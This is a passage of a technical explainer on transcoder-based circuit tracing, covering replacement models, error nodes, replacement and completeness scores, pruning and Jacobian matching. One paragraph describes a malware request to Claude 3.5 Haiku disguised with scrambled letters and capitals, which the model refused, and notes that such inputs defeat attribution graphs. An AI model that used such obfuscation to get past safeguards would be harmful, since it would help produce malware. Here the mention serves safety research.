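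That last explanation is incomplete. Replacing an error node's value with its value from a prompt with a different subject pushed the model toward the other verb, so the error nodes carry some information about the particular sentence. Part of the residual may also come from earlier layers. In a larger Gemma model, Engels and colleagues could predict 6–10% of the SAE error at one layer from the SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into that layer.

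Nobody in this group separated the linear error from the nonlinear error. If removing only the linear part ruined the model's choice of verb, the likely cause would be missing or half-formed features, whereas damage from removing only the nonlinear part would more likely come from the SAE's own distortions.

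## Local replacement models and the size of their error nodes

In the circuits that Marks and colleagues built from SAE features and error nodes in 2024, an edge measures how much one node affects another. The most direct way to measure this is to delete each feature and rerun the model, which takes one run per feature. Marks and colleagues instead estimated the effects from gradients, which is faster but less accurate, according to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper about the open-source library of that name. Ameisen and colleagues kept the error nodes but computed the edges exactly, using what they call a local replacement model, a copy of the network rewritten for a single prompt.

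### Building the model for one prompt

One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". They first run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values, then make three changes.

A local replacement model replaces every MLP with the cross-layer transcoder's prediction of its output, then adds back what the transcoder missed. If an MLP's output at some token was (2, 1) and the transcoder predicts (1.5, 1), the error is (0.5, 0), and the model adds this vector as a constant at that layer and token.

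The third change is to freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation. An attention head computes a weight for each token it can attend to, then applies a linear function to those tokens' vectors and takes their weighted sum. The weights depend nonlinearly on the vectors, but once they are fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size, so fixing the divisor makes that step linear too.

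The features' own activation functions are now the only nonlinear steps left. The input to each feature, before its activation function, is therefore a sum of separate contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution is an edge in the graph. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the edge is

edge(s → t) = zₛ Σ_ℓ wₜ · (M_ℓ dₛ,ℓ).

Here zₛ is the source's activation, dₛ,ℓ is the direction it adds to the MLP output at layer ℓ, and wₜ is the target's encoder direction. The sum runs over the layers the source writes to before the target reads. The matrix M_ℓ maps a vector from the source's token at layer ℓ to the target's token and layer, summing over every path through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

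Suppose a feature on the token "Digital" has an activation of 2, and one head carries it to the last token with an attention weight of 0.4. After the head's linear map, the feature's direction has a dot product of 1.5 with the target feature's encoder direction. The edge's weight is then 2 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2. If the target's other inputs add up to 1.8, this edge supplies 40% of its total input of 3.

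The nodes of the finished graph are active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens (their vectors before the first layer), errors, and candidate output tokens. Embeddings and errors have no incoming edges. A single backward pass through the frozen model gives all the edges into one target, so the computation needed to build a graph grows with the number of active features.

### Why the outputs always match

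The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on the prompt it was built for. At the first layer, the transcoder receives the same vector as the original MLP. Its prediction plus the stored error equals the MLP's output, so the next layer also receives the same vector as in the original model, and so on through every later layer.

The final predictions would match the original model's with any transcoder. If a transcoder always predicted zero, each error would be the MLP's whole output, and the predictions would still match. Matching outputs are therefore no evidence that the features explain anything. A useful measure is how much of the output depends on the error nodes.

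The match also holds for only one prompt, because the errors are specific to the input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. Suppose that on a second prompt the MLP's output is (1, 1) and the transcoder predicts (1.2, 0.8). Adding the stored error from the first prompt gives (1.7, 0.8), which is further from the true output than the uncorrected prediction. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. The local replacement model and the original model can still respond differently to a change in their activations, so a later section covers perturbation tests.

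*Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, contrasts the local replacement model with a full replacement model. A full replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions without correcting them, so its outputs can be wrong. The 50% match rate in the first section came from such a model.

### Influence and the two scores

An error can affect the output directly or through a chain of features. To count both, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1:

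Aₜₛ = |edge(s → t)| / Σᵣ |edge(r → t)|

Each entry of the matrix A is the share of node t's input that comes directly from node s. The entries of A² give the strength of all two-step paths, those of A³ the strength of all three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix adds them up:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Information only moves forward through the network, so the graph has no loops and the sum ends after finitely many terms. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output's row of B. When there are several candidate output tokens, researchers average the tokens' rows, weighting each row by its token's probability.

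*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) briefly defines the two scores that Ameisen and colleagues built on this matrix. The replacement score is the fraction of end-to-end paths that run from the embeddings to the output through features alone. Since nothing flows into an error node, the score equals the total influence of the embeddings, and the remaining influence starts at error nodes. A direct path from an embedding to the output, through attention heads only, also counts as explained.

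The completeness score is the fraction of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. If Iₜ is the influence of node t, with the output itself counted as 1, and εₜ is the share of its input that comes from errors, then

completeness = Σₜ Iₜ (1 − εₜ) / Σₜ Iₜ.

A small graph shows the difference. The output gets 0.8 of its input from feature F2 and 0.2 from an error node. F2 gets 0.7 of its input from feature F1 and 0.3 from another error node, and F1 gets all of its input from an embedding.

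| Node | Influence on the output | Share of input from errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| F2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| F1 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.36 | | 0.44 |

The only path from the embedding to the output has a strength of 1 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is the replacement score. The errors account for the other 0.44. Completeness is 1 − 0.44/2.36, or about 0.81.

That figure averages only over nodes that have inputs. A program that also included the embedding and the two error nodes, treating them as having no input from errors, would report 0.87 for the same graph. The replacement score would not change. A difference of a few points in completeness between two programs may therefore come from which nodes each one includes in the average.

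The two scores are closely related. Imagine tracing the output back one step at a time, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share. In the small graph, the trace ends after one step with a probability of 0.2, after two with 0.24, and after three with 0.56, for an average of 2.36 steps. This is the total in the influence column, and the same holds for any such graph, so

1 − replacement = (1 − completeness) × average number of steps.

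Completeness measures how often a single step backward reaches an error node, while the replacement score measures how often a whole trace does. Ameisen and colleagues say completeness gives more "partial credit" than the replacement score.

### Scores for real dictionaries

For a CLT with 10 million features on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with the same total number of features score 0.37 and 0.78. These numbers appear beside the graphs for one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", so they may describe that prompt rather than the average over the 260 prompts in the test set. The averages also favoured CLTs, and switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change. Larger dictionaries also raised the scores, with diminishing returns.

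The two dictionaries have nearly the same completeness, so a step backward is about equally likely to reach an error node in either. The formula above implies that a trace averages about 2.0 steps with the CLT (0.39 divided by 0.20) and 2.9 with the PLTs (0.63 divided by 0.22). If the PLTs' traces were as short as the CLT's, their replacement score would rise from 0.37 to about 0.57. Most of the CLT's advantage on this score therefore comes from shorter paths. Ameisen and colleagues also measured path length directly, counting only paths that start at an embedding, and found averages of 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs.

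Paths are shorter with a CLT because one feature can write to many later layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph has a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, each activating the next. The CLT reduces them all to features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read and removes the risk that one missing feature will break the chain. But if the original model does strengthen the signal layer by layer, the CLT graph leaves out steps that took place, a risk that Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. A higher replacement score can therefore come with a less accurate account of the mechanism.

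The CLT with a replacement score of 0.61 has a reconstruction error of 11.5%. The score is lower than that error might suggest, partly because reconstruction error is a ratio of squared lengths, while an edge is proportional to length. A vector with 11.5% of another's squared length has 34% of its length. The errors also add up over the steps of a trace, and their direction determines how strongly later features respond to them.

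Better reconstruction or closer outputs don't always improve the replacement score. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors tested many kinds of transcoder on GPT-2. One kind, the skip transcoder, adds an ordinary linear map from the MLP's input to its output. Skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than standard PLTs at the same sparsity, but generally no better replacement scores. This is probably because the linear map also passes on errors from earlier layers. It reduces the squared error at its own layer whatever the source of its input, but only the part of the input that comes from earlier features counts towards the replacement score.

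They also fine-tuned skip transcoders to match the model's output, following Karvonen's method. This reduced the KL divergence of the full replacement model by 39%, from 0.33 to 0.20, and barely changed the fraction of variance unexplained, which went from 0.226 to 0.23. But the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, so the share of influence that starts at error nodes did not shrink. The fall is small, and a different balance between the two training objectives might have avoided it.

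Scores also vary with the prompt. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* computed both scores for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, using SAE features averaged over a turn. Both scores rose with conversation length. The paper suggests that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, but it didn't test this. A fair comparison between two dictionaries therefore needs the same prompts for both.

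### The cost of pruning

An unpruned graph is too large to read. With about a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. They then rank the remaining edges by their strength multiplied by the influence of the node they lead to, and keep the top edges that account for about 98% of that total. They describe both thresholds as arbitrary, and other researchers choose slightly different ones. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), for example, starts with the 4,096 most influential features and keeps 80% of the node influence and 95% of the edge influence.

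To measure what pruning loses, Ameisen and colleagues count the deleted nodes as errors. If we delete F1 from the small graph, all of F2's input counts as error. Completeness falls from 0.81 to 0.8/1.8, or 0.44, and the replacement score falls to zero because no path from the embedding remains. The graph would still correctly show that F2 supplied most of the input to the output.

The table shows how completeness fell as they pruned the graph for a prompt about another invented acronym, IASG.

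| Node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning can generally remove nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing completeness by about 20%. At the default threshold, it reduces the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

Researchers can make a graph smaller by pruning it or by training the transcoder to use fewer features. Lindsey and colleagues found in the joint report that combining the two worked best. They recommend training transcoders with five to ten times as many active features as the finished graph should have, then pruning.

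The diagrams in published papers are even simpler. Researchers group features with similar roles into "supernodes", such as one for all the features that promote words beginning with D, and show only the groups relevant to their explanation. Ameisen and colleagues don't score these diagrams because the diagrams leave out uninteresting but necessary features, such as those that mark the prompt as a maths problem. A replacement score of 0.61 for the full graph therefore doesn't measure how much of the computation the diagram covers.

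Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can make attribution graphs, has versions of the replacement and completeness scores for features that a user has grouped. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines these versions as counting only influence through the grouped features. They have the same names as the original scores, so a reader needs to know which version a paper reports.

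### Prompts that the dictionary can't explain

Error nodes sometimes dominate an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt that asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware for finding passwords, with the request disguised by scrambled letters and random capitals, which the model refused. In the graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Features representing refusal appeared later in the prompt, but the researchers couldn't trace what had activated them. The local replacement model for this prompt still reproduces the refusal exactly.

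They don't find this surprising, since the transcoder had seen little text like it in training. But it is a serious limitation for safety research, where unusual inputs are often the ones that most need explaining. The problem also occurs outside attacks. The joint report on circuit tracing lists error nodes among its main limitations and describes many graphs with too many of them to trace the important circuits.

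A large error influence may be a useful warning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained a classifier to detect mistakes in a model's reasoning from properties of its attribution graphs. The classifier's inputs include the total and average influence of error nodes and many other statistics, such as the number of edges and the strength of the features.

### What the scores leave out

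The scores don't reflect the gap that frozen attention left in the graph for the multiple-choice question about World War II. Ameisen and colleagues give a simpler example, a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", probably with induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier copy of the current word and attend to the word that followed it. The graph shows edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output but not this search, and both scores count those edges as fully explained.

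The graph for the acronym prompt has a milder version of the same problem. In it, the word "National" has almost no influence on "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affected which positions the attention heads attended to. A reader who took the graph as complete would conclude that the word barely affected the model's output.

In principle, researchers could explain an attention weight too. It depends on both the attending token and the token it attends to, so each contribution belongs to a pair of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University instead replaced both the attention layers and the MLPs with sparse, more interpretable parts. *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, published by Neuronpedia, describes these "complete replacement models", and Neuronpedia's website can now draw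 their graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

Taking absolute values also hides how contributions cancel. If a node receives +1 and −0.9 from two features and +0.1 from an error, the error accounts for half of the net input of 0.2 but only 5% of the sum of absolute values. Conversely, if two errors contribute +3 and −3 and a feature contributes +1, the errors have no net effect but make up 86% of the sum. Replacing negative edges with zero, an alternative that Ameisen and colleagues mention, wouldn't solve the problem, since it gives error shares of 9% and 75% in these two cases. Without the signs, we can't tell whether a score overstates or understates the importance of the errors.

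Inactive features don't appear in the graph, and the scores don't fall when they are missing, even if their inactivity helps explain the model's answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that promote answers such as "I don't know", and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these "can't answer" features are off. The researchers found this circuit by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, for whom the features were active.

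Finally, the error nodes and both scores are the same however the features are labelled, so they can't reveal a wrong label. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. From examples in ordinary text, they first thought it was active whenever the sum ended in 5. With that label, a reader of the graph would conclude that the model had already computed the last digit in a general form, when it had only recognised one pair of digits. For addition, they could check a label by plotting the feature's activity for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, but a feature labelled "harmful request" has no such complete list of inputs.

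## Global replacement models and the build-up of error across layers

A global replacement model (the "full" replacement model of the previous section) uses the transcoders' predictions without stored errors, so it can run on any text.

In the version that Ameisen and colleagues built from their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), attention and normalisation also run as usual, with nothing frozen. The attention heads therefore compute their attention patterns from a residual stream that earlier transcoders have already altered.

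### How an error grows

When researchers splice in a reconstruction at a single layer, the SAE or transcoder still receives the original model's activation. In a global replacement model, only the first transcoder does. Suppose the original model would pass x to some MLP, and the replacement model passes x′ instead. The difference between the transcoder's output and the original MLP's output is

TC(x′) − MLP(x) = [TC(x) − MLP(x)] + [TC(x′) − TC(x)].

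TC(x) − MLP(x) is the transcoder's error on the original input, which ordinary training is designed to reduce. TC(x′) − TC(x) is the effect of the altered input. Ordinary training does not target this part, because the transcoder receives x′ only when the whole replacement model runs. This effect can be large even when x′ is close to x. For example, if a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1, raising its input from 0.98 to 1.02 changes its activation from 0 to 1.02.

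A simple formula illustrates the build-up. Let e be the size of the error relative to the residual stream. Suppose each layer multiplies the existing error by g and adds a new error of 0.02:

e(next) = g e + 0.02.

Starting from zero, the error after 17 layers is about 0.81 if g is 1.1, 0.34 if g is 1, and 0.17 if g is 0.9. (The 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT has 17 layers.) The error keeps growing with depth if g is 1.1, but never exceeds 0.2 if g is 0.9. These values are illustrative and weren't measured on a real model.

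Making every transcoder twice as accurate would halve the final error, from 0.81 to about 0.41 when g is 1.1. Lowering g to 1 instead would reduce the error to 0.34. End-to-end training may lower g, because each transcoder then learns from inputs that the earlier ones have altered. But it also lets later transcoders compensate for earlier ones, which Hu and colleagues' bridging loss was meant to prevent.

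In a real network, g depends on the direction of the error. Ameisen and colleagues note that the residual stream grows exponentially with depth in many models, including their own. If the stream grows by 10% per layer and an old error stays the same size, the relative error is multiplied by about 0.91 at each layer. But models also amplify information that later layers use, and an error in the same direction as that information would grow with it.

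The formula also assumes that the new errors all point in the same direction. If they were perpendicular to one another and g were 1, the total error after 17 layers would be 0.02 × √17, or about 0.08, instead of 0.34.

### Agreement over the whole model

To get the 50% match rate cited in the first section, Ameisen and colleagues used random passages from the Pile, a public collection of text. They kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

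Leaving out the easy tokens makes the test harder. If half the test set had been near-certain tokens that the replacement model always matched, the rate would have been 75%. The filter also removes the original model's mistakes, so the result doesn't show whether the replacement model would make them too.

Match rates rose with the size of the dictionary, and CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with the same total number of features. One likely reason is that a CLT feature at layer 2 can write directly to layer 12, so its contribution there doesn't depend on the altered inputs to the layers in between. Another baseline kept the model's own neurons but set weakly active ones to zero, using a threshold at which the remaining neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features. Both kinds of transcoder substantially outperformed thresholded neurons on reconstruction error,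 sparsity and interpretability.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, which studies how Qwen-3 models write, update and read stored facts about a user, reports a much higher figure. Each model was tested on 150 prompts. When PLTs replaced the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original's on 98.7% of prompts for the 0.6-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models (two mismatches each), and on 97.3% for the 4-billion and 8-billion ones (four mismatches each).

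The task was much narrower than predicting tokens from the Pile. Each prompt is for one memory operation and ends partway through a structured answer, and the test scores only the next token. For one of the three operations, the answer has to be "add", "update", "delete" or "none".

It is also unclear whether the test removed the stored errors. The paper builds its circuits with a local replacement model that includes them, but doesn't specify whether the agreement test used that model. The average KL divergences ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0026 nats. The fine-tuned skip transcoders for GPT-2 in the previous section, which had no stored errors, reached 0.20 nats, about 77 times the highest of these values. Very easy prompts could explain such low values. Stored errors could also explain them, since the two models would then differ only by rounding, and the experiments used a low-precision number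 format.

In the paper's smallest model, features for choosing a memory operation had a measurable effect, but features for extracting and recalling facts did not. The paper uses the 98.7% agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. That argument works only if the transcoders produced the agreement without stored errors. Even then, the agreement would show only that the transcoders were adequate for predicting the next token on these prompts.

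Researchers use the term "replacement model" for both kinds, so the term alone doesn't show which kind a paper uses. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a replacement model with error nodes computed from the original MLPs' outputs.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, state that they used no error correction. They studied FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns random noise into an image over four steps, guided by a text prompt. It has 57 blocks, the first 19 of which process text and image in separate streams, each with its own MLP. They replaced the 32 MLPs in the first 16 blocks with transcoders and left the attention layers and the other 41 blocks unchanged.

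Over 512 prompts, the final images had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals, measured in the compressed form the model works with. For two vectors of equal length, a similarity of 0.78 means that the squared difference between them is about 44% of either one's squared length. In the ten examples shown, the overall composition, object placement and style survived, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed.

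Errors could build up more here than in the language model tests, because the result of each step is the input to the next and an error can pass through the transcoders four times. A test that predicts only one token has no such feedback, although a replacement model that wrote a whole paragraph would.

| Study | What the transcoders replaced | Stored errors | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
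| Ameisen and colleagues | All MLPs in an 18-layer language model | No | Next token, where the original was right but under 80% confident | 50% match |
| *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* | All MLPs in Qwen-3 0.6B | Unclear | Next token in 150 structured memory prompts | 98.7% match |
| Mazur and colleagues | 32 MLPs in an image generator | No | Final image for 512 prompts | 0.78 cosine similarity |

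The rise from 50% to 98.7% is therefore not evidence that replacement models improved between the two studies. The image result also cannot be converted into a match rate. Mazur and colleagues conclude that their transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis, but a similarity of 0.78 is hard to judge without a reference point, such as the similarity between two images the original model makes from the same prompt with different noise.

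The replacement score of an attribution graph describes a local replacement model, not a global one. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for training CLTs, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with 70–80% of the variance explained. This doesn't mean that a global model would match the original 80% of the time. Draye and colleagues also tried training directly for a higher replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy.

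### Replacing attention as well

All these models keep the original attention layers, so even a perfect match would show only that the transcoders can replace the MLPs. A replacement that also covered attention would have to reproduce where each head attends and what information it moves.

*Progress on Attention*, an informal report of preliminary work by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes training a layer with many simple heads to produce the same output as an original attention layer. Some of the new heads were interpretable, including ones that appeared to perform induction. But the results were messy, and the researchers couldn't resolve the difficulties in training. They thought the approach could probably work, though not easily.

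The researchers then tried multitoken transcoders, whose features can move information between tokens. Each feature learns its own weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, which suggests that the model spreads some attention behaviours over several heads. But a multitoken transcoder has to take its attention patterns from the original model, so it can't explain why the model attends to a particular token or run as an independent replacement.

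The OpenMOSS team's complete replacement models go further by combining transcoders with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which replaces a layer's attention heads with a larger set of simpler ones, only a few of which are active at a time. Neuronpedia shows which pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to, contributed most to a Lorsa unit's attention. The "Aunt Sally" graph in the previous section lacks this information. Although these models are called "complete", they are not necessarily accurate.

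*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that, for both parts in every layer, the average length of the error was less than 30% of the average length of the original output, and the explained variance was above 60%. The attention replacements were least accurate in the middle layers.

These two limits can both hold because they compare the error with different quantities. An error with 30% of the output's length has about 9% of the output's squared length, while explained variance compares the squared error with the variation around the average output. A layer at both limits would have 40% of its variance unexplained, which is possible if the variance is only about 22% of the squared length and the constant average makes up the rest. The figures are for individual layers, so they don't show how much error would build up if every attention layer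 and MLP were replaced at once.

Better training may reduce the errors. Many of Lorsa's parameters are dead, meaning they never contribute. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to random starting values, because real attention outputs occupy only some of the available dimensions. Starting each group of Lorsa heads in the dimensions used by one original head sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and improved reconstruction.

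### Explaining one prompt and predicting others

A local replacement model of the acronym prompt accounts for the output "DAG", with error nodes representing what its features leave unexplained, but it can't be used to predict the output for another acronym. A researcher can run a global replacement model on the new acronym and then check whether the original model gives the same answer.

A match also shows something a local model can't, that the features and the original attention layers were enough to produce the answer without stored errors. This is reasonable evidence that the explanation doesn't depend on something hidden in the residual, although errors in different layers can occasionally cancel.

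A mismatch is harder to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues call output matching a "hard" test, because one error anywhere in the computation can ruin the result. Even when the final answer differs, many of the CLT's features may still play the roles that the researchers assigned to them, so a 50% match rate doesn't mean that half of the explanations based on the CLT are wrong. A wrong answer also doesn't show which layer failed, whereas each error node belongs to a specific layer and token.

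Ameisen and colleagues describe the long-term goal of circuit research as a set of interpretable units whose connections are also interpretable and hold on every input. They acknowledge that attribution graphs fall short of this because each graph is valid only locally.

### Global weights and interference

The closest thing to such connections in a CLT is the virtual weight between two features. If source feature s adds the direction dₛ,ℓ at layer ℓ, and target feature t has encoder direction wₜ, then

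V(s → t) = (Σ_ℓ dₛ,ℓ) · wₜ,

where the sum covers the layers that s writes to before t reads. Like the dot product between ordinary transcoder features in the first section, this weight is the same for every prompt. Contributions that travel through attention heads are extra and change with the attention patterns.

A complete list of virtual weights would in principle be a wiring diagram of the replacement model, but it is hard to read. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no clear relation to games.

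They attribute this to interference, the accidental overlap between the directions of the millions of features that share the residual stream. As a rough illustration, suppose the directions were random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions. The dot product of two such vectors would typically be about 0.03 in size, but among ten million features, nearly 8,000 would have a dot product above 0.1 with any given target. A real connection with a weight of 0.1 would be hard to tell from these accidental ones.

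These accidental weights do no harm to the model if the two features are never active together, because the source's activation is zero whenever the target is active. Ameisen and colleagues checked how often connected features were active together, using the connections of 1,000 features and about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active on the same token. Some of these pairs may be active together on rarer text, so the result suggests interference without proving it.

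One remedy is to study a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues restricted the virtual weights to features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, and most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. This worked partly because they could list every problem in the domain.

The other remedy is to weight each connection by how often and how strongly the features are active together. Their measure, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

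TWERA(s → t) = V(s → t) × E[zₛ zₜ] / E[zₜ],

where zₛ and zₜ are the two activations and E is an average over tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on tokens where the target is strongly active. If the features are never active together, it is zero, and even a very large virtual weight disappears from the list. Ranking the game feature's connections by TWERA made many more of them interpretable.

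TWERA also changes the order of the connections that remain. For example, a connection with a virtual weight of 0.5 and a weighted average source activation of 1 has a TWERA score of 0.5. A connection with a virtual weight of 0.05 and a weighted average source activation of 20 has a score of 1, so it ranks higher despite its much smaller weight. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small virtual weights with high TWERA scores. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the text used to measure the activations, and a different dataset could produce a different diagram from the same CLT.

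Inhibition is a more serious problem. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, and TWERA gives their connection a score of zero. Features for familiar names suppress Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features in this way, so using TWERA to filter out interference could also remove the connections that explain why the model answers a question instead of declining.

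## How a small error can hide a different mechanism

A replacement model can match the original's predictions on every token in a dataset and still compute them differently. Suppose a network computes |x|, but every x in the test data is positive. A replacement that outputs x unchanged has no error on that data but is wrong for every negative number. Adding negative numbers to the test would expose the mistake. But two models can also work differently and give the same output for every possible input, as two sorting algorithms do, and comparing their outputs can't distinguish them.

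Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a CLT with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function from the original model's, and so might make large errors on unusual inputs. They hope to reduce this risk by training the CLT on varied text and to match the output of every layer, not only the final prediction. Two toy models show how a transcoder can match layer outputs and still get the mechanism wrong.

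### One feature for a repeated input

The toy model that Olah built is a single layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. It uses two ReLU units per coordinate:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the same units as the original.

Olah then made 5% of the training inputs copies of a single point p, which has a 1 in each of its first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere. Leaving out the zeros, p = (1, 1, 1). The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which adds

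p ReLU(λ p · x − b)

to the output, where λ and b are constants. This feature is active on p and outputs p. The original network has no such unit. It handles the three coordinates of p separately, as it does for any other input.

Both mechanisms reconstruct p perfectly, but the original needs three active features to process p and the memorised mechanism needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favours adding the extra feature. Olah found that such features form only when training combines repeated data with pressure for sparsity, and that whether they form depends on the product of the two.

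With λ = 1 and b = 2, the memorised feature's activation is ReLU(p · x − 2). The table shows its output for four inputs. In Olah's trained transcoder, the features for the three separate coordinates had rotated so that they were inactive on p. The last column illustrates this by adding three features with encoder directions such as (1, −½, −½), each of which is active when its own coordinate exceeds the average of the other two.

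| Input | Correct output | Memorised feature alone | With the rotated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.75, 0.5) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

The last column is correct at p and when only one coordinate is positive, but wrong in between. These mistakes may barely raise the average error, because inputs near p are rare. If each coordinate is independently nonzero a tenth of the time, all three are nonzero in one ordinary input in a thousand.

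A memorised feature can be faithful, because language models do memorise some texts and a faithful transcoder should reproduce that. Olah's transcoder was unfaithful because the original network had memorised nothing. This was easy to see because the network's weights were known. In a transcoder for a language model, the same kind of feature could reflect something the model memorised or be an artefact of the transcoder.

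### Matching the Jacobian

The two mechanisms give the same output at p, but they respond differently to small changes in the input. Raising the first coordinate by 0.1 changes the original network's output to (1.1, 1, 1) and the memorised feature's output to (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). The original network's Jacobian, the matrix of these responses, has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorised feature's Jacobian has ones everywhere.

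Olah therefore tried adding a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians to the transcoder's training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between their entries, which is 6 in the example. The penalty makes sense beyond this example because a ReLU layer's Jacobian describes what the weights do without depending on arbitrary choices in how they are written down. The Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active neuron, formed from that neuron's input and output weights. Reordering the neurons leaves the sum unchanged, and so does doubling a neuron's input weights while halving its output weights.

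A language model's MLP has a Jacobian with millions of entries for every token, so calculating the penalty directly would take a great deal of computation. But the penalty equals the average of ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖² over random vectors v whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the example, the difference between the Jacobians turns v into −(v₂ + v₃, v₁ + v₃, v₁ + v₂). Each of the three coordinates has an average square of 2, which again gives 6. Each training step only has to compare how the two layers respond to one random direction, which takes little computation.

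In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature. The features for the three coordinates stayed slightly rotated, so the repair was not perfect.

Olah also describes a way for a transcoder to satisfy the penalty without learning the right mechanism. It can give a feature large weights and a very negative bias, so that the feature is barely active but has a steep slope. For example, ReLU(100x − 99.99) has a value of only 0.01 at x = 1, but a slope of 100. A sparsity penalty proportional to activation would be very small for this feature. A penalty closer to a plain count of active features, like the one Olah used, reduces the advantage of this solution.

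Because of superposition, a perfect match may not even be desirable. Suppose a network spreads one feature over ten neurons, each of which also helps represent other things. When the feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the feature and nine small ones for whatever else those neurons represent. A transcoder that matched all ten components would reproduce side effects of how the network stores its features. Nobody has yet established how much of a real Jacobian consists of such side effects, so it is unclear what score a faithful transcoder should get.

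The scores measured so far are low. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues treated the Jacobians as long lists of numbers and computed their cosine similarity, using the same 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues used. By this measure, transcoders appeared to become less faithful as they grew, although larger dictionaries usually reconstruct activations better.

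Lindsey and colleagues propose replacing an MLP with a set of small matrices, only a few of which are active on each token. At the same L0, this matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did. The results are preliminary, and comparing at equal L0 favours the matrices, because each one can respond to many input directions while a transcoder feature can respond to only one.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similarity of about 0.3 at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. A sparse model can't reach 1, so this score is better than it looks. If the MLP were equally sensitive in all 2,560 dimensions of its input, the best possible score with 64 active features would be √(64/2560), or about 0.16. Real MLPs are more sensitive in some directions than others, so the true limit is higher.

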